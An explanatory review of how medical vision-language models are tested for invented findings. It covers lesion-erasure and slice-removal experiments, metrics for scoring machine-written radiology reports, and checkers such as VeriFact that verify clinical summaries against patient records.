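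A brain scan consists of many slices, so researchers can remove the evidence by leaving out slices, without painting over anything. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) used MRI scans from 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had metastases, which spread there from elsewhere. The models had to name the type of tumour or answer "unsure". The researchers then removed every slice on which two neuroradiologists had marked tumour or the swelling around it, and asked again.

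The right answer was now "unsure", and a neuroradiologist who read 30 of the reduced scans without knowing the diagnoses chose it every time. On scans taken after an injection of contrast dye, MedGemma 27B still named a tumour type for 76.1% of patients, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 58.9%, Qwen3-VL for 31.1% and GPT-5.4 for 26.7%. The rates were lower on T2 scans, which show swelling well, at 27.8% for MedGemma, 22.2% for Gemini, 1.1% for Qwen3-VL and 10.0% for GPT-5.4.

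The prompt may have encouraged guessing, because a request to distinguish two tumours implies that one is present. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 more explicitly to choose "unsure" if the evidence was insufficient, its rate fell from 26.7% to 20.0% on the contrast scans and from 10.0% to 2.2% on the T2 scans.

The experiment had no control in which the researchers removed the same number of tumour-free slices. When they reversed the order of the slices in the complete T2 scans, which shouldn't affect a diagnosis, GPT-5.4 changed its answer for 14.4% of patients and MedGemma 27B for 48.9%. Some of the "unsure" answers may therefore have been reactions to a shorter or interrupted scan. The confident diagnoses were still unsupported, because the images no longer showed the tumour.

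### Erasing only the lesion

Black rectangles and missing slices make a scan look strange. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used a less conspicuous method called inpainting, in which software fills a chosen area with tissue that plausibly matches its surroundings. Their main test has 219 images with a lesion and 288 without, from colonoscopies, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds, and MRI and CT scans. It uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a polyp in this image?"

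For each lesion, researchers made two altered images. In the erased image, software filled in the lesion. In the control edit, it filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion untouched. A model that relies on the lesion should stop reporting it in the erased image but still report it in the control edit. The researchers also used unedited images without a lesion.

A model "denies" a lesion if it says the lesion is absent or declines to decide and refers the case to someone else. The evidence sensitivity gap (ESG) is

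ESG = share of erased images on which the model denies the lesion − share of control edits on which it denies the lesion

Suppose four invented models answer questions about 100 polyps, with an erased image and a control edit of each, and about 100 unedited images without polyps:

| Invented model | Denies polyp in erased images | Denies polyp in control edits | ESG | Reports a polyp in unedited polyp-free images |
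|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the polyp | 88 | 10 | 0.78 | 8 |
| Always says "absent" | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Says "absent" whenever it detects editing | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Says "present" for any picture of a bowel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If only the erased images counted, the model that always says "absent" would rank first. The control edit corrects this ranking, because that model also says "absent" when the polyp is still there. The model that detects editing gets no credit either, because both altered images contain an edit. It reports a polyp in every unedited image, including those that have none.

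The ESG doesn't measure accuracy. A model that denies 50 of 100 erased polyps and none of 100 intact ones has an ESG of 0.5, and so does a model that denies all 100 erased polyps and 50 of the intact ones. The first model still reports half of the erased polyps, and the second misses half of the intact ones. Gurram and colleagues therefore also give the share of lesion images that each model answered correctly.

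The researchers tested nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October and November 2026. With the lesion present, the models were correct on 82.9% to 88.8% of images. After the researchers erased it, the models still reported it on 41.1% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 61.6% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of images, averaging 53%. Their ESGs were between 0.27 and 0.47. These differences were hard to see from ordinary accuracy on the images with lesions, which varied by less than six points across models, while the rate of reporting erased lesions varied by about 20.

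When the researchers sent a plain grey image with the same question, none of the nine models reported a lesion, and every model asked for a better image each time. This result is much better than in the experiments with missing scans, probably in part because the instructions here offered that response and told the models never to report a finding they couldn't see. But a blank-image test can establish little, because the same models often reported a polyp when the image showed a bowel without one.

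On unedited images without lesions, the models reported a lesion in 9.0% to 30.9% of cases. The 41% to 62% on images with the lesion erased is therefore not the rate at which they would invent lesions in ordinary use. The comparison is imperfect because some of the unedited images show different parts of the body from the images with lesions. But the difference suggests that something in the erased images still pointed to disease, possibly the surrounding tissue, an instrument, traces of the edit or part of the lesion itself.

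### Had the lesions really gone?

If the software left part of a lesion behind, a model that reported the lesion would be right. Gurram and colleagues therefore asked two specialists to check a sample of images without telling them which ones had been altered. A gastroenterologist judged the colonoscopy images and a radiologist judged the rest.

The specialists still saw the finding in 16 of the 36 erased images made with the same software as the main test, and accepted the other 20 as free of it. The erasures therefore failed the researchers' preset standard, which in practice allowed none to show the finding. On those 16 images, the nine models reported the finding 64.6% of the time, and many of those answers may have been correct.

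On the 20 accepted images, the models still reported the lesion 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%). Each model did so on 5 to 12 of the images. The specialist had answered "cannot tell" for five of the 20 images and a definite "no" for the other 15, where the rate was 37.8%. So incomplete erasure explains some of the main result, but probably not most of it.

This is still a small check. Only one specialist judged each type of image, the gastroenterologist co-wrote the paper, and the researchers chose the rule for analysing the accepted images after the radiologist finished. An earlier check with two trainee doctors gave a weaker result. On the ten erased images in which neither trainee saw the finding, the models reported it 26% of the time, about as often as on ordinary lesion-free images. More radiologists are now reading the sample.

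Expert readings are imperfect too. The radiologist reported a finding in 5 of 29 unedited images that were supposed to have none. Some of those images may show disease that nobody labelled, and the radiologist may have misread others.

### Edited images and ordinary ones

Even a perfectly erased image is still an edited one, and models may react to it differently than they would to images in a clinic. The control edit removes much of this problem but can't show how a model behaves on unedited images. To test that, Gurram and colleagues took 103 pairs of frames from colonoscopy videos. Each pair had one frame with a polyp and one without, usually less than a minute apart. They calculated the same kind of gap, using the polyp-free frame in place of the erased image.

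They tested three of the commercial models this way:

| Model | Gap on edited colonoscopy images | Gap on unedited video frames |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The gaps were smaller on the real video frames than in the edited test. They should have been larger if strange-looking edits had caused the models' poor results. The gaps shrank largely because the models missed more polyps, finding 64% to 71% of those in the video frames and at least 95% of those in the edited test. Video frames are harder to read, and the camera may have moved between the two frames of a pair. Some "polyp-free" frames may also contain a small polyp, because the dataset marks only polyps that doctors later removed.

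A high score on edited images doesn't guarantee a high score on real ones. MedScope-4B, a small model that the same researchers trained on edited images, had an ESG of 0.76 on their main test. On the video frames, its ESG was 0.24, the same as before the training.

### Yes-or-no questions

Yes-or-no questions make it easy to see whether an answer has changed, but patients and doctors rarely use chatbots this way. The wording of the question can also affect the result. Some of Gurram and colleagues' questions named the finding, and others asked only whether there was an abnormality. The nine models reported 27% of the erased polyps when the question mentioned a polyp and 52% when it didn't. The questions that name the finding are the fairer test, because a "yes" to the vaguer question could be correct if the image showed some other problem. When the question named the finding, the models still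 reported 38% to 54% of the erased lesions across all types of image.

The researchers also asked three models to describe any abnormal findings in 36 of the images, without suggesting one. The models mentioned the lesion in 69% to 86% of the original images and in 39% to 53% of the erased ones. So models sometimes report an erased lesion even when the prompt doesn't suggest one. But 36 cases is a small sample, and a judge model classified whether each description mentioned the lesion.

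Warnings made only a modest difference. When the researchers added a warning that a question might name something absent, and that reporting it would be a serious error, the rate fell from 54% to 44% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 53% to 47% for GPT-6 Astra. For Gemini 4 Argon it rose slightly, from 41% to 43%.

### Focal and diffuse disease

Erasing works best for a focal lesion, one with a clear boundary, such as a polyp. Many diseases don't produce focal lesions. Fluid in the lungs from heart failure can change a whole chest X-ray, so an editor would have to repaint most of the picture to remove it. Gurram and colleagues excluded 623 diffuse findings from their chest X-ray data, along with any lesion that covered more than a fifth of an image.

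Focal lesions can also leave signs outside their boundary. A brain tumour pushes nearby tissue aside, and a breast mass may cast a shadow on an ultrasound. If someone erases only the mass, a model or a good radiologist could still suspect it from the shadow. With a collapsed lung, filling in the marked area may not remove the signs doctors recognise it by, which are a thin line at the edge of the lung and the lack of normal lung markings beyond it.

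The occlusion test has the same weakness. Two radiologists checked the marked areas in Lotfinia and colleagues' X-rays, and each accepted at most one of the 15 areas marked for fluid in the lungs as covering the main site of the disease. For diffuse conditions, swapping in another patient's X-ray is more practical because it requires only a reliable label for each X-ray, with no boundary to draw. However, the new X-ray also shows the other patient's heart, bones, tubes and other diseases.

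## How are machine-written imaging reports checked for invented findings?

Yes-or-no questions test one finding at a time, but many developers want their models to draft whole radiology reports. A radiology report is a radiologist's written account of a scan, usually in five parts. The indication gives the reason for the scan, the technique lists the views, and the comparison lists any earlier scans the radiologist looked at. The findings describe what the images show, and the impression gives the overall conclusion. Models usually write the findings, the impression or both.

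Imaging reports are harder to check than yes-or-no answers because no answer key covers all the acceptable wordings. The findings from a chest X-ray may run to seven sentences, and those from a CT scan to many more. One radiologist might list every normal structure while another mentions only what is abnormal. A sentence can also be half right if it names the correct disease but puts it on the wrong side of the body.

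Radiologists don't fully agree on how many errors a report contains. In *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists marked false findings and omissions in 200 chest X-ray reports, half of them written by models. Their error counts had an intraclass correlation of only 0.21, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means none.

### What models invent

Some models report findings that have little to do with the scan. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that write CT reports. One of them, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy (removal of the womb) in 84% of the scans in an abdominal dataset, and in 86% of those where the radiologist had described a prostate. Another model, CT-CHAT, reported atelectasis (partial lung collapse) in 57% of the chest scans where the radiologist had mentioned it and in 49% of those where the radiologist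 hadn't, so a doctor would learn almost nothing about the patient from that finding.

Models also get the details of real findings wrong. On the abdominal scans, one of the better models gave most of the sizes that radiologists had measured, but only 58% of its sizes were right. Doctors use cut-offs of 6 and 8 mm to decide how to follow up a lung nodule, so an error of a few millimetres can change a patient's care. Reporting a finding on the wrong side of the body can matter even more if the patient is about to have a drain put in.

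A third kind of fabrication is a comparison with an earlier scan that the model never received. Radiologists usually have the patient's previous scans, so they often write "unchanged" or "new from prior exam". Models trained on these reports without the earlier scans learn to copy such phrases, according to *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025). *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found references to earlier scans in 43.0% of a model's reports. Deleting sentences with these references from the training data and retraining the model cut the references by 99.8% but lowered a score for clinical accuracy by 4.0%.

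Giving the model the earlier scan also reduces invented comparisons. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft model for chest X-rays that accepts the previous X-ray and report as input. A version trained without this earlier material made comparisons in about 75% of its reports. The full version made significantly fewer when the researchers withheld the material, so it had partly learned when a comparison was possible.

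Invented comparisons with earlier scans are unusually easy to detect. If the model had no earlier scan, any such comparison in its report is unsupported, so software can search for comparison phrases. The automatic counter in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) agreed with radiologists on over 80% of reports and tended to overcount on the rest.

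### Counting shared words

For other fabrications, researchers usually compare the model's report with the one a radiologist wrote about the same scan, known as the reference. The oldest measures count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Dividing its length by the number of words in the model's text gives the precision, and dividing it by the number in the reference gives the recall. The score, called F1, combines the two:

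F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the radiologist writes "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung) and the model writes "small left pneumothorax". The one shared word is a third of the model's text and half of the radiologist's, so the precision is 1/3, the recall is 1/2 and the score is 0.40. The correct statement "no air in the pleural space" also shares one word, "no", but it is six words long, so its precision is 1/6 and it scores 0.25, lower than the invented collapsed lung.

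In a full report, the error barely lowers the score. If the reference has 40 words and the model reproduces all of it except this phrase, 39 words match and the score is 0.96.

BERTScore, a later measure, compares vectors that represent the words' meanings. It can match synonyms, but it still measures general similarity, and two sentences about a pneumothorax are similar even when they contradict each other.

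### Labels and graphs

Medical measures extract the clinical content of two reports and compare it. The program CheXbert marks which of 14 labels, such as pneumothorax or pleural effusion, apply to each report, and researchers calculate an F1 score from the labels. This catches an invented pneumothorax, because the label is positive in the machine-written report and negative in the radiologist's. But the labels don't record size or side, so a small pneumothorax on the left and a large one on the right get the same label. They also don't cover some invented claims, such as a hysterectomy.

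RadGraph turns each report into a graph of body parts and observations, with links for relations such as "small" describing "pneumothorax". According to *RadAgents* (2025), the comparison considers whether each term is positive or negative in context, but otherwise the terms must match literally. The example pair would therefore correctly score 0, but so would "no air in the pleural space" and "no pneumothorax", which mean the same thing.

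### Judge models that count errors

GREEN, introduced in 2024, uses a language model to compare the two reports. The judge lists the matching findings and sorts the errors into six types: false findings, missing findings, wrong locations, wrong severity, comparisons that aren't in the reference, and missing changes since an earlier scan. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) gives the formula:

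GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

A report with four correct findings and an invented pneumothorax gets a GREEN score of 4/5, or 0.8. Adding correct findings makes the error count for less, so padding a report can raise its score. When Corbière and colleagues repeated the text of each report, its GREEN score rose by 0.08 on average.

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) ignores normal findings and weights abnormal ones by their consequences. An urgent finding has a weight of 1, one that changes the patient's care but can wait has 0.5, a minor one worth recording has 0.25, and an expected change, such as a worn spine in an old person, has 0. The basic score is the credit for correct findings minus the weight of false ones, divided by the total weight of the findings in the reference report.

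Suppose the reference describes one moderate pleural effusion (weight 0.5) and the model reports it correctly. If the model also invents an extra rib in the neck (0.25), it scores (0.5 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5, or 0.5. If it instead invents a tension pneumothorax (1), which can kill within minutes, the result is negative, and a second formula that keeps scores above −1 converts it to −0.33. Reporting this patient's chest as normal would score 0. CRIMSON also deducts credit for placing a finding in the wrong lung, or for misstating the size of a nodule under 6 mm by more than 2 mm.

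RadMatch, a measure from Corbière and colleagues, uses a language model to extract the findings from each report separately and then match them. Fixed rules and the model then grade the differences. The output is a count of errors, each tied to particular findings so that a radiologist can check it. Three radiologists reviewed its decisions on 60 scans and confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted. They agreed less often about severity, upholding the grade for only 75 of the 100 errors it had graded as clinically significant.

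### Checking each sentence and its box

Bannur and colleagues introduced another approach, RadFact, together with MAIRA-2. A language model checks whether each sentence in the machine-written report follows logically from the reference report. For example, "small left pneumothorax" does not follow from "no pneumothorax", so it counts as unsupported. A sentence that correctly reports a pneumothorax but wrongly adds that it has improved also counts as unsupported. Logical precision is the share of sentences that are supported, and it falls when a model invents findings. RadFact also checks each reference sentence against the machine-written report. Logical recall is the share of reference sentences that are supported, and it falls when the model omits findings.

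MAIRA-2 can also draw boxes around the part of the X-ray that a sentence describes. RadFact counts the location as correct if at least half of the boxed area lies inside the reference boxes for the matching sentences. Sentences that report normal findings, such as "lungs are clear", don't need a box.

On one test set, the reference report supported more than 70% of all MAIRA-2's sentences. Among sentences with boxes marking a finding's location, 33.5% were right about both the finding and its location. Among the boxed sentences that the reference supported, 68.8% had an acceptable location. The reference therefore supported only about 49% of the boxed sentences (33.5 / 68.8). The overall figure is higher because it includes all the sentences that report something as normal, which are easier to get right.

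A box drawn on the image lets a radiologist quickly check the matching sentence, but it doesn't show that the model used that part of the image to write the sentence. A model that invents a left pneumothorax can still draw a box at the top of the left lung, where one could plausibly appear.

### Agreement with radiologists

Researchers test a measure by checking whether it ranks reports in the same order as radiologists' error counts. They usually report Kendall's τ_b, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is reversed. Without ties, a τ_b of 0.6 means the measure orders 80% of pairs of reports correctly, and 0.2 means 60%.

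For years the standard test was ReXVal, a set of 200 chest X-ray reports whose errors six radiologists had counted. No model wrote these reports. They are real reports about other patients, chosen because they scored well against the reference on one of four automatic measures. Newer tests use reports that models wrote, or CT reports into which a language model inserted errors:

| Measure | ReXVal, all reports | ReXVal, same X-ray only | Model-written chest X-ray reports | CT reports with inserted errors |
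|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| CheXbert | – | 0.15 | −0.07 | – |
| RadGraph | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | – | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Another radiologist | 0.81 | – | – | 0.40 |

The "same X-ray" column comes from Schwartz and colleagues. The CheXbert result on model-written reports comes from *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and the rest comes from Corbière and colleagues. The last two columns count only clinically significant errors.

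Schwartz and colleagues found that report length alone predicted the radiologists' error counts on ReXVal with a τ_b of 0.55, which may explain why word overlap does fairly well in the first column. When they compared only reports on the same X-ray, ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric, no longer agreed with the radiologists' counts. On model-written reports, even GREEN and CRIMSON did far worse than on ReXVal, and reports with better CheXbert scores had slightly more errors.

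RadMatch's lead comes from its own developers' tests, and the ranking of the other judge models isn't stable. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) ran several measures with the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, on reports from nine types of imaging. GREEN reached 0.42, RadFact 0.31 and CRIMSON 0.22, the reverse of their order on the CT reports. The choice of language model probably explains part of the reversal, because CRIMSON's developers built it around GPT-5.2, while the released version of GREEN runs on its own small model.

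Simply counting errors may work as well as more elaborate scoring. On model-written chest X-ray reports, Bologna and colleagues got a τ_b of 0.56 by adding up the errors that GPT-4.1 mini listed under GREEN's instructions, compared with 0.33 for the GREEN formula. Corbière and colleagues also got 0.56 on such reports by asking RadMatch's language model, in a single question, how many significant errors there were. RadMatch's steps make the count easier to check but don't seem to make it more accurate. But on the reports from nine types of imaging, where experts had given overall marks instead of counting errors, the error total agreed with those marks much less well than the GREEN formula did.

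All these figures mix invented findings with omissions and other errors. Schwartz and colleagues tested false findings separately in 100 model-written reports, measuring how often each measure correctly identified which of two reports contained more of them. CRIMSON was right 76% of the time by either radiologist's count, compared with 50% for guessing. GREEN was right 52% of the time by one radiologist's count and 59% by the other's, and RadFact 58% by both. None of the other measures that use a reference was clearly better than guessing for both radiologists. Even one radiologist's counts predicted the other's only 58% to 71% of the time, depending on whose counts were used to predict the other's. CRIMSON's result is encouraging because its developers didn't run the test, but 100 reports is a small sample.

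### True findings the radiologist left out

All these measures compare the model's report with a radiologist's, without using the scan. If the radiologist left out a true finding, a model that includes it appears to have invented it. In one CT scan, a model described a catheter running from the oesophagus into the stomach. The radiologist hadn't mentioned one, so RadMatch counted an error. But the patient was on a breathing tube, and such patients often have a feeding tube as well, so the catheter may well have been there.

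Errors are harder to notice when the model's report matches the radiologist's. If both miss a tumour, the reports agree. A model that hasn't seen the earlier scan may also score a match when it invents the word "unchanged", because the radiologist, who had that scan, wrote the same word.

A thoracic radiologist who reviewed 20 of MAIRA-2's reports accepted 123 of the 135 sentences (91%) without changes. The reports came from the test set where RadFact rated roughly 70% of sentences as supported. The gap may come partly from true findings missing from the reference reports and partly from RadFact's strict scoring of half-right sentences.

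This weakness also affects a study of CT reports by Corbière and colleagues, which compared models with a fixed report that describes every patient as normal. In 38 of 41 tests, the CT models' reports contained significantly more serious errors than the fixed report. The models added 0.4 to 3.2 unsupported significant claims per report, more than the number of significant findings they got right. Some of these claims may have been true findings that radiologists had left out. But on two of the datasets, even the best-placed model would have matched the fixed report only if 43% to 69% of its unsupported claims had not been errors, so omissions are unlikely to explain the whole result. Chest X-ray models did better, beating the fixed report in 6 of 30 tests.

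RadRef, a measure by Schwartz and colleagues, uses a vision-language model to examine the X-ray instead of relying on a reference report. The model answers two questions about each of 69 findings: whether it is present, and whether the chest is free of it. If the model answers "yes" to both, the finding's estimated probability is near 50%, which is little evidence either way. Five free-text descriptions of the X-ray by another model can raise the estimate. RadRef counts a finding as false when the report lists it as present but its estimated probability is below 25%.

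RadRef avoids errors from the radiologist's omissions but introduces errors from the vision models' mistakes. In the test on false findings, it was right 53% of the time according to one radiologist and 62% according to the other. It also scored 23.4% of radiologists' own reports below an empty report. When the researchers switched to a smaller vision-language model, RadRef's overall agreement on ReXVal fell from 73% of pairs to 43%, which is worse than guessing.

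### Disturbing the image behind each phrase

CLEAR, published in October 2026, tests whether a phrase depends on the image without asking another model what the image shows. It resembles the experiments that erased lesions, but works on free text. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, describe these steps:

1. Software splits the model's report into short phrases that someone could check against the image.
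2. MAIRA-2 draws a box around the region each phrase seems to describe. If it finds none, CLEAR uses the whole image.
3. CLEAR blurs that region and gives the altered image to the original model with the same instructions.
4. It measures whether the phrase survives in the new report and how much the match between image and phrase has weakened.
5. A small statistical model combines these measurements into a risk between 0 and 1 that the phrase is a hallucination.

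CLEAR tests whether a phrase in a report depends on the scan by blurring part of the image. If "small left pneumothorax" disappears when the top of the left lung is blurred, the phrase probably depended on that region. If it stays, the model may have produced it from patterns it learned in training. The test needs no reference report, so a hospital could in principle run it on a new scan.

The researchers tested CLEAR with four vision-language models on four datasets, two of reports and two of open-ended questions. Its AUROC, here the chance that a hallucinated phrase gets a higher risk score than a supported one, ranged from 0.68 to 0.80. It scored higher than all eight rival methods in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. With MedGemma on a large set of chest X-rays, for example, CLEAR scored 0.80 and the best rival method scored 0.77.

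The paper's abstract highlights a different number for that case, an area under the precision-recall curve of 90%. This measure rises with the proportion of phrases that are hallucinated, which was evidently high. One rival method scored 72% on it despite an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing. The AUROC better indicates how many errors CLEAR would make.

The researchers also used the reference report in grading, to decide which phrases were hallucinated. Two language models compared each response with the report, and the researchers kept the labels on which both models agreed. If CLEAR correctly gave a low risk to a true finding that the radiologist had left out of the report, the main test would count that as a mistake.

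A smaller test partly avoids this. The researchers took 100 supported phrases and changed one detail in each, such as the side, the severity or whether the finding was present. Two clinicians reviewed all 200 phrases with the images. CLEAR's AUROC was 0.80 for report phrases and 0.82 for answers to questions, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for the better of two competing methods. However, the introduced errors may differ from those models make on their own.

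CLEAR is least reliable on statements that something is normal or absent. They appeared in 80% of its false alarms and 87% of the hallucinations it missed, though a high share is expected because reports contain so many of them. Blurring part of a healthy lung doesn't create a pneumothorax, so the statement "no pneumothorax" is likely to remain after blurring whether or not the model had examined the lung. That statement is a dangerous error if the patient does have a pneumothorax.

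It is also unclear how much of CLEAR's performance comes from the blurring. Results hardly changed when the researchers used a much lighter blur, blacked out the region or filled it with noise, which they take as a sign that the method is robust. But a light blur may leave a large finding visible, and if it works as well as hiding the region completely, some of the signal may come from elsewhere. The statistical model also receives information about the phrase itself, including whether it asserts a finding. Blurring an unrelated area of the same size, like the control edits in the lesion experiments, would help separate these effects.

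## How is a text checked against the record, and can the checker be trusted?

A summary of a patient's notes is easier to check than a report on a scan, because the source is also text. A reader can look for the notes that support each statement. But a record can contain hundreds of notes, and searching them all for every sentence would take a doctor longer than writing the summary unaided. Researchers therefore increasingly use language models to check summaries, although these models also make mistakes.

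### Splitting, searching and labelling

Most automatic checkers work in three steps. First, a language model splits the text into short claims, a step called claim decomposition. A search then finds the passages in the record that seem most relevant to each claim. Finally, a judge model reads each claim with its passages and labels the claim supported, contradicted or not addressed. The usual score is the share of claims that the record supports.

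Suppose a model writes this summary for Ana, the invented patient: "Ana's HbA1c was 7.4% in March, and her last eye examination was normal. Her doctor referred her to a dietitian because her blood sugar had risen. She had a blood clot in her left leg in 2014."

As before, her record contains the March result but no eye examination, and it mentions the clot only as "L DVT". It also contains an earlier HbA1c result of 7.1% and an April note referring her to a dietitian for high cholesterol. A checker might produce these labels:

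| Claim | What the search finds | Checker's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her HbA1c was 7.4% in March | The March result | Supported | Supported |
| Her last eye examination was normal | Nothing relevant | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Her doctor referred her to a dietitian | The April note | Supported | Supported |
| Her blood sugar had risen | Both HbA1c results | Supported | Supported |
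| The rise was the reason for the referral | The April note | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| She had a clot in her left leg in 2014 | Recent notes about leg cramps | Not addressed | Supported |

The sentence about the dietitian is hard to split because the false part is the stated reason for the referral. If the model produces only "her doctor referred her to a dietitian" and "her blood sugar had risen", it removes the error before the judge checks the claims.

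The checker gets the clot wrong because its search misses "L DVT", as the chatbot's search did earlier, so a claim that the record supports looks invented. A chatbot and a checker that use the same search will tend to miss the same notes. This checker wouldn't have caught the chatbot's false claim that Ana had no history of clots.

The checker finds support for three of the six claims, or 50%, when the correct figure is 67%. Without the claim about the reason for the referral, the summary would score 60%. If the checker had labelled whole sentences instead of claims, it would have found none fully supported, and the summary would have scored 0%.

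### VeriFact and the clinicians

Researchers at Stanford built a checker of this kind, described in *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025). *NEJM AI* published a later version of the study in December 2025.

VeriFact splits the record as well as the text. It turns every note into a list of short facts and stores them with the date, the type of note and the type of author. For each claim, the best version searches these facts by both wording and meaning, uses another model to reorder the results, and passes the top 50 to the judge model. The judge gives a label and a reason. The "not supported" label covers both contradictions and claims that the record only partly supports. In the preprint, the open model Llama 3.1 70B did both the splitting and the judging.

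According to one summary, a 77-year-old man had needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. He did have both septic shock and a breathing tube, but the notes showed that doctors had inserted the tube for a procedure. VeriFact correctly labelled the claim "not supported".

The researchers tested the system on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. For each patient, they took a doctor's account of the hospital stay and had Llama write another from the notes. They split both accounts into sentences and, separately, into shorter claims, for a total of 13,290 statements. (The data released to match the published article, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), contain 13,070.) Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the reference. In the 478 cases where all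 three disagreed, other physicians decided the label. The first round took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label.

VeriFact agreed with the reference labels up to 92.7% of the time, while the best agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. The published version raises VeriFact's figure to 93.2%, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). The preprint concludes that VeriFact probably checks facts better than the average clinician. But 92.7% is its result on sentences, and 88.5% is the clinicians' result on short claims. These are the preprint's figures for the model-written accounts:

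| Type of statement | Clinicians' agreement with one another | VeriFact's agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Short claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

VeriFact was therefore eight points ahead on sentences and level on short claims. This comparison favours VeriFact because the reference is a majority vote, which is more reliable than one clinician's label. Suppose there are only two labels, and each clinician independently picks the right one 94% of the time. Two clinicians will then agree on 89% of statements. The majority of three will be right 99% of the time, so a fourth clinician would agree with it on 93%. By this rough calculation, a typical clinician measured against the majority vote would score about 93% on short claims and 90% on sentences. VeriFact would be behind on short claims and ahead on sentences, which suggests that it is about as good as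 a clinician.

Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well a checker finds errors. In an example in the preprint, VeriFact labelled 27 of a summary's 30 claims as supported. If those labels were right, a program that called every claim supported would be correct 90% of the time but would miss all three claims that weren't.

The three clinicians rarely all labelled the same claim "not supported". When at least one of them gave that label to a claim from a model-written account, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. This is close to the 33% expected if one clinician always disagreed with the other two, since only one of the three pairs would then agree. The reference labels are therefore least certain for claims that may be unsupported, which are the ones a checker most needs to catch.

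VeriFact did worse on the accounts that doctors wrote. Those doctors knew things from the bedside and from wards whose notes aren't in MIMIC-III, so the available record didn't support much of what they wrote. VeriFact often labelled such statements "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed". Even with those two labels merged, agreement was only about 79%. The same problem could arise when a doctor edits a model's draft and adds something the patient has just said.

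The number of facts retrieved had the largest effect on accuracy. Agreement improved as the researchers raised this number from 5 to 50, and was still improving when they reached the limit of their hardware. Searching earlier admissions as well as the current one also helped. Giving the judge model the facts in date order rather than in order of relevance made little difference, so Chung and colleagues suggest that its labels hardly depended on timing. That is a concern because confused chronology was the most common error in the Google study when the model had the full notes. A checker that ignores dates could accept the claim that a patient takes a drug now because a 2021 note prescribed it. VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true, including mistakes that a later note corrects.

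### How finely to split a text

The case for splitting a text into short claims is that whole sentences can be hard to judge. A sentence can be partly right, and clinicians may disagree about how to label it. Doctors also write fragments, instructions and questions, none of which is true or false. In the VeriFact data, 19.8% of the sentences from doctors' accounts could not be labeled properly for such reasons, compared with 0.4% of the short claims from the same accounts.

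However, splitting can create errors that weren't in the text. One summary listed several tests, including a chest X-ray, CT scans and a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests hadn't found. Llama turned part of this into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound can't show. If the judge flags the claim, the summary loses marks for the checker's mistake.

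Language models also differ in how finely they split a text into facts. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) used language models to split 2,168 clinical notes of four types from three hospital systems, then built 987,266 pairs of texts to test whether one text in each pair follows from the other. Reviewers, including clinicians, found that Google's Gemini produced relevant and correct facts, while Llama-3 produced fewer facts and was inconsistent. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models produced up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others.

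The way a summary is split into claims changes the reported error rate even when the text stays the same. Suppose a summary contains one false statement. If one model splits the summary into 10 claims and another into 26, the error rate is 10% with the first and 3.8% with the second. Rates per claim from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies split the text the same way. Counting errors per summary avoids much of this problem, although longer summaries tend to contain more errors.

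### Checking numbers by calculation

Searching for relevant passages is a poor way to check some claims about numbers. For example, if a text claims that a patient's potassium never rose above 5.5 during a hospital stay, the search may return fifty results below 5.5 but miss one that could be higher.

A system called DOSSIER instead translates a claim into a query that a program can run on the tables of laboratory results, vital signs and medications. For the potassium claim, the query would retrieve every result above 5.5 during the stay. An empty answer supports the claim, because the query covers the whole table. A programmer can also inspect the query easily, but it can fail without warning. If the hospital stores some potassium results under another name, the query will miss them, and an empty answer could wrongly confirm the claim.

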